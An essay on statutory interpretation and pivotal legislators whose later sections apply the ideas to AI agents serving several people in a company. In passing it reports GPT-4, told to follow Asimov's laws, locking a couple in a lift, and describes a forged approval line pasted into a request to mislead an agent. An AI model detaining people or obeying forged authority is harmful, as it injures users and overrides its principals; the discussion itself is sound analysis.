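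The election law scholar Richard Hasen had dated the decline earlier. In 2013 he counted an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 from 1991 to 2000, and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. Both studies attribute the decline to polarisation. According to a later paper by Hasen and Jim Buatti, described on Election Law Blog, his study also found that overrides had become more partisan.

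For example, the Court ruled in 2007 that Lilly Ledbetter had waited too long to complain of unequal pay. Congress was not in a position to reverse the ruling at the time, and Senate Republicans blocked a bill to do so in 2008. After that year's elections, Congress passed one in 2009, almost entirely with Democratic votes.

According to SCOTUSblog, Christiansen and Eskridge expected overrides to recover as interest groups, agencies and states pressed Congress to update old laws. No comparable count seems to exist for the years since 2012, but The Intercept (2020) reported that overrides had fallen out of use over two decades.

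These counts exaggerate how often Congress and the Court come into conflict. Christiansen and Eskridge separate "restorative" overrides, in which Congress accuses the Court of misreading an earlier law, from those that only update or clarify policy. The law professor Deborah Widiss notes on Election Law Blog that they classify only a minority as restorative. Nourse, in a comment on the same blog, reports that agencies were involved in 70% of the overrides and that Congress took the agency's side against the Court in three-quarters of those, or about half of all overrides.

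Overrides, like oversight hearings, could be rare either because the threat works or because Congress seldom carries it out. Polarisation makes the second explanation more likely, because overrides became rarer as the two parties found it harder to agree. Justices can therefore expect their ruling to last whether they set the limit at 250 acres out of loyalty to the enacting coalition or at 800 because they prefer it.

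## Should pivotal legislators' views carry legal authority?

A justice who sets the limit at 250 acres out of loyalty to the enacting coalition still has to explain why that coalition deserves her loyalty, and why the senator who held out for the word "small" deserves special attention. McNollgast's account of how bills pass supports the claim that the senator's vote caused the storm relief bill to become law. But a model of voting cannot prove that the senator's understanding of "small" should bind a judge, because that is a claim about what judges owe to legislators.

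People can cause a law to pass without having any authority over its meaning. The Archbishop of Dubuque helped end the filibuster of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by telephoning a senator, but nobody thinks judges should have consulted him on how the Act applies to job tests.

McNollgast write that their method need not rest on a theory of how courts ought to behave, because even people who feel no loyalty to Congress need to know what it agreed to. For example, a judge who wants to pay larger farms needs officials to carry out her ruling and Congress to keep funding it, so she has to predict who will object. But McNollgast also conclude that legislative intent is an important element of any morally persuasive method of interpretation, and that conclusion needs a separate argument.

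### From cause to authority

The most direct argument for giving pivotal legislators' views legal authority is that the bill could pass only after its coverage was narrowed from "any farm" to "any small farm." A judge who reads "small" as the sponsor wanted is in effect applying the version that could not pass.

Rodriguez and Weingast rely on this argument. They call their focus on the pivot "in part an accounting device" and write, "We do not privilege the pivot." The concession has authority because "the changes as well as the resulting text are part of the law". If the holdout also told the Senate that only wheat farmers deserved help, and the sponsors changed nothing in response, that opinion has no authority.

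This is much easier to defend than the claim that her views bind judges. But Rodriguez and Weingast also want to assess court rulings from the vantage point of the pivotal legislators, which goes further. When the concession is a vague word, a judge has to rely on someone's account of what it means. The sponsor and the holdout both voted for "small", but under this approach the judge should prefer the holdout's account of the word.

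One possible justification for giving a pivotal legislator's views legal authority is that the sponsor would have accepted her reading, while she would have rejected his. Suppose no farm gets anything without the Act. She would most like a limit of 200 acres, but would rather have any limit below 400 than no Act. The sponsor, who wants 800, would accept those limits too. Her power to say no is therefore a good reason to reject any reading above 400, but not a reason to choose 200 over 390.

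Another argument treats judges as agents of the legislature. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the prevailing view is that judges interpret the law Congress made and do not make law themselves, though purposivists and textualists disagree about how best to do this. McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *What is New in the New Statutory Interpretation?*, argue that the Constitution and the limited role of the courts require judges to follow the will of a law's authors, and that a judge who sets that will aside is not interpreting. But the principal in this argument is Congress, not a single senator, so a judge who accepts it still needs Rodriguez and Weingast's point about the concession to have a reason to consider the holdout's views.

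McNollgast's main argument is that faithful enforcement keeps bargaining possible. This is a good reason for judges to be predictable, but a weaker reason for them to follow the pivot. If every judge read statutes using only a dictionary, the holdout would know to ask for "250 acres" instead of "small". McNollgast would answer that being this precise takes legislators too much time. How much this matters depends on whether legislators notice what courts do, which Nourse doubts.

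### One senator, one vote

If a bill needed 60 votes and got exactly 60, every yes vote was necessary, so the holdout was no more essential to its passage than the other 59 senators who voted for it. She differs from them in her willingness to vote no, and the Constitution does not give a senator's vote more weight for that reason.

McNollgast can reply that a judge who studies the holdout is looking for the terms of the deal, not counting votes. The senators who would have supported any storm relief bill cannot help with that, because they set no terms. This is a good answer as long as the judge treats the holdout's words only as evidence of the deal and not as law.

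Justice Scalia and other textualists objected on more formal grounds that only the text of a bill passes both chambers and goes to the president, who has no chance to veto a senator's speech. Bell (1999), in *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent*, sets out the premises behind this view, which are that the vote on the bill is the only event that counts, that members vote only on the text, and that they rarely share an intention.

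Bell accepts that members rarely share an intention, but he denies that they vote only on the text. He argues that a legislature owes the public an explanation of its laws, so members should consider the official explanations when they vote, and judges should treat a vote for a bill as a vote for its text and those explanations. The explanations he counts are mainly committee reports and floor managers' statements. On his view, the floor manager's answer about farms of 300 acres carries weight because the public can read it, and it does not matter whose vote the sponsors needed.

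His main example shows how much cause and authority can differ. After cars and motorcycles hit several pedestrians, a city council votes 18 to 13 to ban "motor vehicles" from a park. Someone then asks a court whether the ban covers motor boats. The council's majority leader swears that ten members were worried that it might but kept quiet because the council would have rejected an exemption for boats.

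Suppose those ten were among the 18. Without them the ban would have had eight votes, so they certainly caused it to pass. But they hid their understanding because they expected to lose if they revealed it. A judge who gave it legal force would be granting them an exemption they could not have won. McNollgast would also give it no weight, because nobody conceded anything to the ten, and the majority leader described their worries only after the vote. (Bell would allow the boats for a different reason. The committee's report explained the ban as a response to accidents on the roads.)

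Nourse answers the complaint that it is undemocratic to let a few people speak for Congress by comparing Congress to a company. Courts rely on what a company's agents do, and nobody says that company law therefore ignores shareholders. She adds that a judge should rely on a report or a sponsor's statement only if it represents what a majority thought. By that standard, the holdout's account of "small" counts if her colleagues accepted it, not merely because they needed her vote.

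### Rewards for holding out

If judges give special weight to reluctant legislators, legislators have a reason to seem reluctant. Suppose a senator would happily vote for the storm relief bill as it stands and values its passage at 10. If she pretends to hesitate, the floor manager may give her an assurance that judges will later enforce, worth another 4, but there is a 20% risk that the sponsors will give up on the bill. Her expected gain from pretending is 0.8 × 14, or 11.2, which is more than the 10 she would get by supporting the bill openly, so she pretends.

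If five senators do the same, and each adds an independent 20% risk, the bill's chance of passing falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each can then expect only 4.6, less than half of what each would have had if all had voted yes at the start.

But legislators already bluff, because a bluff can win them better wording regardless of what judges do later. The pivot reading increases the reward for bluffing only when a senator settles for an assurance instead of a change to the text. If judges ignored assurances, a senator with a genuine worry would have to ask for an amendment, which also takes time and may sink the bill. The objection is therefore a reason to trust changes to the text more than promises about it, but a weaker reason to ignore promises altogether.

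The filibuster makes the problem more serious. In 1964 the 44 Democrats who voted to end debate on the Civil Rights Act would have needed only seven Republicans to make a majority of the Senate. Because southern Democrats were filibustering, the bill's supporters needed 23. If we rank the Republicans from most to least willing to support the bill, the filibuster moved the decisive vote from the seventh to the 23rd. The filibustering senators were defending segregation, and many of them came from states that kept most black citizens from voting. If judges then read the Act narrowly out of respect for the 23rd Republican's views, the filibuster limits the law in court as well as in the Senate.

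Defenders of the pivot reading have a partial answer. The southern senators' own views do not count, because they were outside the coalition. The Republicans who ended the filibuster could have let the bill die, and a judge who ignores what they asked for applies a bill that could not have become law. Judges also accept other effects of the filibuster, since none would enforce a civil rights bill that most senators supported but a filibuster killed.

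Deciding whether a law exists is different from deciding what an unclear one means. The Constitution requires both chambers and the president to approve a bill, but the two-thirds threshold for ending a filibuster came from the Senate's own rules, which the Senate can change. Someone who thinks the Constitution protects legislative minorities can therefore respect the House, the Senate and the president as veto players without giving the same respect to a filibuster. Others can reply that the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules. Even if that earns the filibuster equal respect, its history is a good reason not to resolve every remaining doubt in favour of the most reluctant supporters. Section 703(j) binds judges because Congress enacted it, and the unspoken hopes of the senators who wanted it have a much weaker claim to authority.

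### The textualists' bargain

Textualists also treat statutes as bargains but draw a different conclusion. Judge Easterbrook wrote in 1984 that Congress wanted the compromise, not the aims of the interests on either side. Selby, in *Must Courts Respect Hidden Legislative Bargains?*, considers this argument the central justification for modern textualism and treats law professor John Manning's version as the most complete.

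Manning does not rely on the simple point that only the text passed both chambers. He accepts that this tells judges which words are law but not how to read them. His argument, as Selby reconstructs it, has four steps:

1. A bill must pass two differently chosen chambers and go to the president, which in practice requires more than a bare majority. Small states also have equal votes in the Senate, and the Constitution tries to protect that equality even from amendment.
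2. The Constitution therefore gives political minorities an unusually strong right to demand compromise as "the price of assent".
3. Any odd or incomplete provision may be the result of such a demand. A judge cannot find out afterwards whether it was, or whether the law would have passed without it.
4. A judge who tidies up the provision may be taking away what a minority won, so judges should enforce clear words even when the result is strange.

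McNollgast would agree with most of the first two steps. They would dispute the third because they think a careful reader can often discover the bargain. If the storm relief Act covered hail but did not mention sleet, Manning would leave sleet out in case someone had insisted on the omission, while McNollgast would try to find out whether anyone had.

Supreme Court rulings include both situations. The table lists four that Selby discusses.

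| Case | What the justices knew about the bargain | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| *Block v. North Dakota* (1983) | House reports showed that a 12-year limit on suits over federal land was part of a deal with the executive branch | Held the state to the limit, although time limits do not usually bind states unless the law mentions them |
| *Stewart v. Abend* (1990) | Authors, publishers and film studios had negotiated a copyright law, but nobody had recorded what the disputed words meant | Stayed close to the literal wording |
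| *Barnhart v. Sigmon Coal* (2002) | Lobbying and veto threats had surrounded the bill, but nothing pointed to a deal on the disputed clause | Enforced an odd gap |
| *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010) | Congress had dropped a rule that investment advisers' fees be "reasonable" after the industry objected | Declined to let judges second-guess fees that an informed board had approved |

The coal case is the hardest to defend as respect for a bargain. A 1992 law required companies that had signed agreements with the miners' union to pay for retired miners' health care, along with companies related to them and the successors of those related companies. It did not mention the successors of the signing companies themselves, which have a closer connection to the miners than the successors it covered. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, thought the gap might be a compromise, and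 that such deals were "not for us to judge or second-guess". It might equally have been an oversight in a very complicated law.

Selby gives several reasons to doubt that oddities usually come from bargains. A nonpartisan office drafts much of the legislation in the House. He cites research by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman finding that members more often learn about a bill from its legislative history than from its text. And only a few members may know about a concession. The bill might have failed without it, but it might also have failed if everyone had known.

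Manning concedes that there is no empirical basis in any given case for presuming either a compromise or a mistake, and he relies on the Constitution instead. Selby replies that protecting minorities' right to bargain does not require judges to protect every bargain that might have happened. The historical evidence is inconclusive, as Manning accepts. Eskridge has argued that early American judges gave the text great weight but did not think "the judicial power" committed them to a single method.

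Manning's argument works well against a judge who overrides a clear limit because it frustrates the law's purpose. It is less convincing against a judge who consults the record to interpret an unclear one. If the aim is to protect the concessions a minority won in exchange for its votes, judges should welcome evidence of what those concessions were. The textualist's best reply is that members would then put into the record what they could not get into the bill. McNollgast try to prevent this by giving different weights to different kinds of statement, but a textualist who thinks judges will misuse those weights still has reason to stick to the words.

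### The bargain nobody remembered

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, gave tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State". If a state did not set up an exchange, the federal government did. The tax authorities paid the credits in both cases, and opponents of the Act sued, arguing that the phrase covered only exchanges that states had set up.

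In *Halbig v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit agreed with the challengers. It reasoned that "legislating often entails compromises that courts must respect", and that judges should leave an apparent drafting error for Congress to fix unless the result crossed a "high threshold of unreasonableness". In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld the credits by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the structure and context of the Act, and rejected a reading that would undermine one of its central purposes and that the people who passed it had probably not intended. The dissenters thought the words were too clear to allow any reading but the challengers'.

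The bargain the D.C. Circuit suggested was at least possible. The Senate had ended debate on the bill with exactly 60 votes, the minimum needed, so any supporter could have demanded terms. One of them might have wanted to withhold the credits to push states into running their own exchanges.

But Selby reports that there was no direct evidence that even one lawmaker wanted this. The New York Times interviewed more than two dozen Democrats and Republicans who had worked on the law, and they described the wording as a mistake. McNollgast would give those interviews little weight because they came years after the vote. Lawmakers' silence at the time is better evidence. A senator who had won such a large limit on the credits would have had reason to make sure officials knew about it, and colleagues whose states might lose the money would have had reason to object.

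The pivot reading therefore supports the majority's result, although Roberts did not need it. A judge who looks for the bargain finds no evidence of it, so presuming one means enforcing a deal that nobody remembers making. A textualist can answer that some deals leave no trace and that the next case may involve one. That is true, but the textualist's approach would deny people credits to protect a concession that may not exist.

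### Reasonable purposes

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, Harvard law professors whose 1950s teaching materials shaped modern purposivism, told judges to assume that legislators were "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes", according to *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*. On this view, a judge must respect "small" as a limit, but she interprets it by asking why a sensible legislature would include it. If the reason is that large growers can afford their own losses, a farmer with 300 acres and no savings might qualify. The holdout's personal intent would not decide the case.

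The purposivist's strongest point is that a pivotal legislator's motives may be bad or irrelevant. Suppose she wanted the word "small" in the statute only to keep money from a rival family of growers. A judge has to apply the word, but has no obvious duty to use her grudge to decide cases the word leaves open.

McNollgast's best response is that laws often stop short of their purposes because their supporters lacked the votes to go further. In *United States v. Sisson* (1970), the Supreme Court told judges to respect how far Congress was prepared to go, especially when a law's limits reflect a compromise between competing policies. A judge who assumes that one reasonable mind wrote the storm relief Act may miss the compromise in it. She will also tend to take its purpose from the opening sections and the speeches, which the most enthusiastic supporters usually write. Nourse similarly argues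 in her book that if Congress reasoned as well as purposivists suppose, its statutes would be clear enough not to need their help.

### Old laws and new circumstances

Eskridge has argued since 1987 for "dynamic" interpretation, in which judges also consider how society and the law have changed since a statute passed. The case for this approach grows stronger as the statute ages. *Weber* reached the Supreme Court 15 years after the Civil Rights Act passed, and the dilemma for employers that worried Justice Blackmun had arisen in those years. If the pivotal senators never considered a question, any authority their views have over it rests on guesswork about what they would have said.

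McCubbins and Rodriguez object that updating statutes gives judges too much discretion, because it lets unelected judges decide which changes in society matter. If the old bargain has become bad, they argue, the present Congress can replace it. They admit, though, that a definition of "interpretation" cannot by itself show that judges should prefer the enacting legislature's wishes to the present one's.

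Proponents of dynamic interpretation answer that Congress may be unable to act. A committee chair or 41 senators can block an amendment that most members want, and a few well-placed members protected Judge Pratt's clean air ruling from repeal in this way. Neither holding to an old bargain nor changing it is neutral, because today's veto players can protect whichever reading the judges choose. The argument for following a pivotal senator is therefore strongest soon after a law passes, on a question she bargained over, and it weakens as time passes or the question moves further from that bargain.

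### Work that judges may not be able to do

Even a judge who accepts the argument may be unable to apply it. Rodriguez and Weingast published their study of the Civil Rights Act 24 years after the ruling in *Weber*. An appeals judge who works 2,000 hours a year and decides 300 cases has less than seven hours for each. She could ask both sides for expert evidence, but they would hire political scientists who disagreed, and she has no training in choosing between them.

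Nourse doubts that judges can identify the pivotal members at all, and expects them either to pretend that they have or to analyse voting patterns, which they are ill equipped to do. A judge who picks the wrong senator as pivotal might do worse than one who never tried to identify a pivotal member.

The difficulty varies by case, however. In the North Dakota case, the bargain was in the House reports, and in the case about advisers' fees, comparing two drafts was enough. Lawyers can do that work and explain it in a few pages, but they cannot easily show which of 71 senators would have changed sides over a particular clause. A judge with limited time could reasonably accept evidence of a specific concession when the parties can point to it, and otherwise decide the case without trying to reconstruct the coalition.

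### The Court in 2025 and 2026

In *Mechanisms of Interpretive Change*, Bruhl (2025) describes how the Supreme Court moved towards textualism in statutory cases over several decades, though he thinks textualism may be splitting into rival versions. He also notes that the Court told judges in *Loper Bright* to find a statute's "best meaning". That phrase leaves open whether evidence of a bargain can make one meaning better than another.

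In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justices Sotomayor and Gorsuch both considered the bargain behind independent commissions. Sotomayor relied on an amendment and a committee report, so she did not need to identify a pivotal legislator. But the majority decided the case on the Constitution, which overrides even a bargain that everyone agrees Congress made.

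## Should an AI give more weight to whoever had to approve an instruction?

Many organisations now use AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as sending files and changing records. A manager may need a colleague's consent before giving an agent an instruction, and the agent, like a judge reading a statute, may then have to work out what an unclear word covers. If judges should interpret "small" in light of what the holdout demanded, perhaps an agent should interpret its instructions in light of what the approver demanded.

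*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) cites McNollgast's work and applies ideas from statutory interpretation to AI, but it does not test the idea of giving more weight to whoever had to approve an instruction.

### Models that read the same rule differently

Some developers train a model on a list of written principles, a method called constitutional AI. In one step, a judge model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the training then favours answers like the winner. If the judge counts hurt feelings as "harm", the new model learns a stricter rule than if the judge counts only physical injury. He et al. compare the principles to statutes and point out that the people who write them leave nothing like a legislative history to help with unclear words.

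To show how far a reading can be stretched, they told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and had to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during an epidemic, the model decided to lock them in the lift to keep them safe.

For their main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the published principles behind Claude, Anthropic's AI models. Five judge models then read real conversations between people and a chatbot and decided whether the chatbot's answers complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one disagreed in more than 85%.

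The researchers then told the models how to read the rules, using 12 strategies they had written: a narrow one resembling textualism, a broad one resembling purposivism, and ten from a 2012 book on legal texts by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner. On five of the most disputed rules, giving every model the same strategy usually made them agree more often, although some strategies had little effect on agreement for some rules. When the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite answers, models given no strategy tended to give the broad one's answer.

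Finally, they had a model rewrite five rules until different strategies gave nearly the same results. They scored disagreement from 0, when every strategy leads to the same answer, to 1, when the strategies split evenly. A rule requiring answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty scored 0.265 on average. The rewritten version, which only forbids answers that "promote or condone" them, scored 0.027.

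But the two versions have different requirements. An answer that explains how Roman slave markets worked, without comment, satisfies the new rule but may break the old one. The researchers kept only revisions that most of their human reviewers thought had not substantially changed the meaning, and they acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still differ from what its writers intended.

Suppose the rule needed someone's approval, and she gave it only because the rule said "oppose". The revision would take away the concession she had won, and the score would still improve. None of the 12 strategies involves asking who approved a rule, or on what terms.

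### Which instructions come first

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a "chain of command" for handling conflicting instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. The chain of command also covers agents that must fill in missing details themselves while limiting real-world side effects.

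Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar order for Claude's principals, with Anthropic first, then "operators" (the businesses and developers that deploy Claude), and then users. The order is not strict. For example, an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests.

These orders rank people by their role in a conversation, so they do not by themselves settle a dispute between two users. If a company sets up its own agent, its head of sales and head of security may both be users. The company can settle their disputes in advance, because Anthropic lets operators widen or narrow what users may change. For example, the company could tell the agent that the security team decides which customer data may leave the company and that the sales team decides which partners receive it. Congress can do much the same by defining "small" in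 the Act.

An agent often hears about an approval second-hand. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in emails, documents and reports from its subagents (other copies of Claude that it has put to work) as information, not commands. By the same logic, a subagent's report that Security has approved a transfer is some evidence of an approval, and Claude still has to judge how strong that evidence is. If a report passes through five agents, and each has a 5% chance of garbling it, it arrives intact only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

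Anthropic also asks Claude to be more cautious about messages that loosen its limits than about messages that tighten them. If a user pastes in text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. But if the text is only a request to be more careful, Claude can comply.

This asymmetry also makes sense for approvals. An agent could act on an unverified note that Security wants to send less data, but check a note that Security will allow more. If the first note is false, the partners only wait a little longer, but an agent that acts on a false note of the second kind will have sent out thousands of customers' records before anyone finds the mistake.

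### Agents that serve several people

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models on 75 tasks in which an agent represents one party while talking to another, such as a vendor. The agent has to stay loyal to the party it represents without refusing that party's reasonable requests. The vendor has no authority over the agent, so this problem differs from one in which a company's own managers disagree. An agent with several managers is more like a government agency that answers to the president and both chambers of Congress.

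Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on disagreements of this sort. In one test, simulated employees with authority levels from 1 to 10 send the agent requests at the same time. A chief executive might tell it to stop developing a product and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to keep going and post updates on his personal blog. The agent should put the company's interests ahead of personal favours, and requests from senior people ahead of conflicting requests from junior people.

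The researchers scored how well each model picked the requests to carry out. If a model should accept four requests, and accepts three of them along with one it should have refused, it scores 75. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 97.3, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. The researchers also measured how often each model's work met simple requirements, such as a word limit, in the requests it should have accepted. The table shows how some models did when the requests were compatible and when they conflicted.

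| Model | Compatible requests | Conflicting requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94% | 91% |

Nearly every model did worse when the requests conflicted, although the drop for GLM-5.3 was small. The test gives each person one level of authority over everything, and few companies work that way. If the head of sales is at level 8 and the head of security is at level 6, an agent that goes by level will send out customer data when Sales asks, even if Security objects. Yang and colleagues say the levels are a feature of the test and not a recommendation. They think authority should come from an explicit policy that people can check, and that relying on seniority alone could worsen existing inequalities of power.

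Another of their tests is closer to divided authority because it covers who may see a particular resource. For example, a director of human resources may ask for the company's total spending on salaries, but an engineer may not. Some of the simulated users claim permissions they do not have. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, with a privacy score of 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to an answer.

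An agent that gave extra weight to approvers could believe a false approval or treat every possible objection as a veto. These results come from invented companies and from chat interfaces that have no separate role for each user. They also concern conflicts in which the researchers had already decided who had authority over what. They do not show whether an agent would interpret an unclear instruction better by asking what an approver had insisted on.

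### The customer database

Suppose a head of sales tells an agent to share "the customer database" with the company's partners. The database holds contact details, purchase histories and notes of complaints. Sending customer data outside the company requires the security team's approval. The approval form shows that Security first refused, then signed after the request was limited to contact details. A colleague in marketing, whose approval wasn't needed, has told the agent that the partners obviously need everything.

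The broad reading is more likely from the wording alone, because "the customer database" normally means all of it. Suppose the agent gives that reading a probability of 0.6 and the narrow one, contact details only, 0.4. Suppose also that forms like this one are right 90% of the time, and that the rest are wrong because, for example, they are out of date or belong to a different request.

Bayes' rule gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the narrow reading and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the broad one, so the probability of the narrow reading is now 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.86. The marketing colleague's message is cheap talk. If he would have sent it whatever Sales and Security had agreed, it should not change this probability.

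The right choice also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the agent sends too little, it can send the rest later, but if it sends too much, it probably cannot get the data back. The table shows which choice has the lower expected harm before and after the agent reads the form.

| Cost of sending too little | Cost of sending too much | Better choice before reading the form | Better choice after reading it |
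|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Contact details | Contact details |
| 1 | 1 | Everything | Contact details |
| 3 | 1 | Everything | Contact details |
| 10 | 1 | Everything | Everything |

In the top row, the agent should send only contact details, even though the broad reading is more likely, because 0.4 × 50 is much more than 0.6 × 1. The form makes no difference here. The form matters most when the two mistakes are about equally bad, or when sending too little is somewhat worse.

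The bottom row might apply if a model of heater had started catching fire and the partners needed purchase histories to warn its owners. By the calculation, the agent should send everything, although Security has approved only contact details. That is hard to accept, because the calculation treats Security's limit only as evidence of what the head of sales meant. If the company has put Security in charge of what leaves the building, the head of sales cannot authorise the transfer of purchase histories even if she meant to. The agent should take the emergency to Security rather than treat a probability of 0.14 as permission.

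So the agent has to ask both what the head of sales meant and what she was entitled to order. A judge reading the storm relief Act does not face the second question in the same way, because the holdout had no further say once the bill became law, whereas security can still change its decision.

### How a company differs from Congress

For McNollgast, any legislator who holds a veto gate is pivotal. Inside a company, though, the power to stop something may be only leverage. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a related distinction in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions.

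In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the boss finds out, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his suggestion, provided their interests are close enough. If the boss succeeds 30% of the time and the subordinate 80%, she makes the real decision in 30% of cases and he makes it in 56% (0.7 × 0.8), although she has the formal right to decide all of them.

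Security's formal authority may likewise matter little if one officer has to approve 200 requests a day. Her signature on a request she had no time to read is almost no evidence of what the request should cover. The form in the database case is much better evidence, because it shows that somebody read the request and objected to part of it.

Other people have leverage without formal authority. Suppose the only engineer who can export the database refuses to do it until Sales adds his brother's firm to the list of partners. He can block the transfer just as Security can. But the company hired him to export files, not to choose partners, so the agent has no reason to treat his wishes as the company's. A senator may vote no for any reason, and the wording she wins becomes law if the bill passes, whereas a company gives its approvers the power to refuse for a particular purpose.

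An agent should therefore give weight to Security's decisions about data, but little to its opinions of the partners. If the head of sales gave in to the engineer and put his brother's firm on the list, the agent should normally follow the list, because choosing partners is her job. But it should not give the engineer a say in what "partners" means. Otherwise people would have a reason to obstruct requests in order to gain influence over agents, much as senators could gain by pretending to hesitate.

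Approving a request is also different from writing it. A lawyer who confirms that a contract is legal has not endorsed its prices. If Security had signed the form without comment, the agent would not know whether the officer had in mind a list of phone numbers or the whole database. Similarly, the president's signature on a finished bill is weak evidence of how the president understood it.

Approvers also tend to err toward too many limits, since their job is to catch risks. If a request needs five approvals, and each approver has a 10% chance of adding a limit that the company doesn't need, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. An agent that settled every unclear word in the approvers' favour would make this worse.

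### Writing for the machine

Once people know that agents read approval forms, they will have reason to write the forms to influence the agents. A security officer could add conditions that the head of sales never saw. A salesman could paste "Security has approved full access" into his request. If this happened so often that the forms were right only 60% of the time, the form in the database case would leave the two readings equally likely, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6.

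Congress has some protection against this because members can contradict a floor manager before they vote. A company could get similar protection by counting a condition only if the approver entered it under her own login and the person making the request accepted it before the approval took effect. An approver who padded a condition would then have to argue for it with a colleague. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend checking authorisation outside the model and tracking where information came from, instead of relying on written instructions to the model.

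### Asking

The most important difference is that the agent can usually ask. A judge cannot ask the senators of 1964 what they had accepted, and even if she could, McNollgast would ignore anything they said after the vote. But if Security tells the agent today that the partners may also have purchase histories, that is a new permission, and the agent no longer needs to know what Security meant last month.

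The head of sales gave up part of what she wanted in order to get the form signed. If the agent asks her privately what "the customer database" covers, she can say "everything", just as the sponsor of the storm relief bill can say that "small" hardly limits anything. The agent should instead ask her and Security together, or ask whoever the company has put in charge of the disputed point.

Being able to ask the requester and the approver would also allow a better test of McNollgast's method than McNollgast could run. Researchers could collect approved requests that contain an unclear word and, before any dispute arose, ask the two people separately what they had agreed. They could then check the readings of agents using different methods against those answers. They would also learn how often an approval hides a disagreement by counting the requests on which the two people's answers differed.

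### What the law expects of human agents

Courts have long had to decide what human agents should do with unclear instructions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised their rulings in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* in 2006. An agent's authority depends on his reasonable understanding, when he decides how to act, of what the principal has said and wants to achieve.

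A human assistant who had seen only the instruction could perhaps reasonably believe that the company wanted its partners to have the complaint notes, but not if he had also seen the limit on the form. What an agent can reasonably believe depends on what it knows, and an AI agent with access to every form and email may know much more than a human assistant would. The AI therefore has a reason to consult the record, and the company has a reason to think about which records it lets the AI see.

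Agency law also makes it clearer whose wishes count. The company is the principal, and the head of sales and the security officer are its agents, each with authority over some of its business. So the company's wishes count, and the approval process is evidence of them because the company set it up.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so these duties fall on people, not on the AI. A company could still reasonably want an AI agent to follow them.

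### Four ways to handle the request

An agent that gets the instruction about the customer database could give extra weight to Security's limit, follow the text, follow the highest-ranking person, or ask before acting.

The argument for giving the approver more weight is that Sales could not have got permission without accepting the limit. An agent that ignores the limit carries out a request that nobody with authority over the data approved. The argument is strongest when the company gave the approver authority over the disputed point, the record shows a specific change she demanded, and nobody is available to answer a question. It is weak when the approver signed without comment, and weaker still when she only happened to be able to delay the request.

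If the agent follows the text, everyone who can read the instruction can predict what it will do. Nobody can change the result by forging a form, and managers soon learn to write "customer contact details" if that is what they mean. This approach is best for a company-wide policy, because most people who have to follow it will never see the approval forms. But in the database case, it would release the complaint notes. It also works only if the words are clear enough for different models to read them the same way, and the five judge models that He and colleagues tested often disagreed about a single sentence.

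Obeying the highest-ranking person is quick and makes one person answerable for the decision. It makes most sense when two people with authority over the same thing give incompatible orders and there is no time for discussion. If two warehouse managers disagree about which doors to open during a fire, the agent should obey the more senior one. Rank is a poor guide in the database case, because the head of sales may outrank the head of security without having any authority over customer data. The chief executive might be able to overrule Security, but the agent should first make sure he knows about Security's limit, because otherwise he may think he is approving a routine transfer.

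Asking before acting works best when the action is hard to undo and somebody can answer quickly. But if an agent handles 500 small requests a day and asks a two-minute question about each, people spend almost 17 hours a day answering. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, but considers it a fault to ask more questions than necessary in simple tasks.

Too many questions can also defeat the purpose of asking. A security officer who gets hundreds of them will start to approve whatever the agent suggests. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she keeps formal authority but the agent gains real authority, because it decides how to word the questions.

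The agent in the database case can combine these approaches. Both readings of "the customer database" include contact details, which Security has approved sending, so the agent can send those now. It can then ask the head of sales and Security whether the partners may have anything else, and send nothing more until they answer. A judge who has to decide whether a 300-acre farm is "small" cannot put off the hard part of the question this way.
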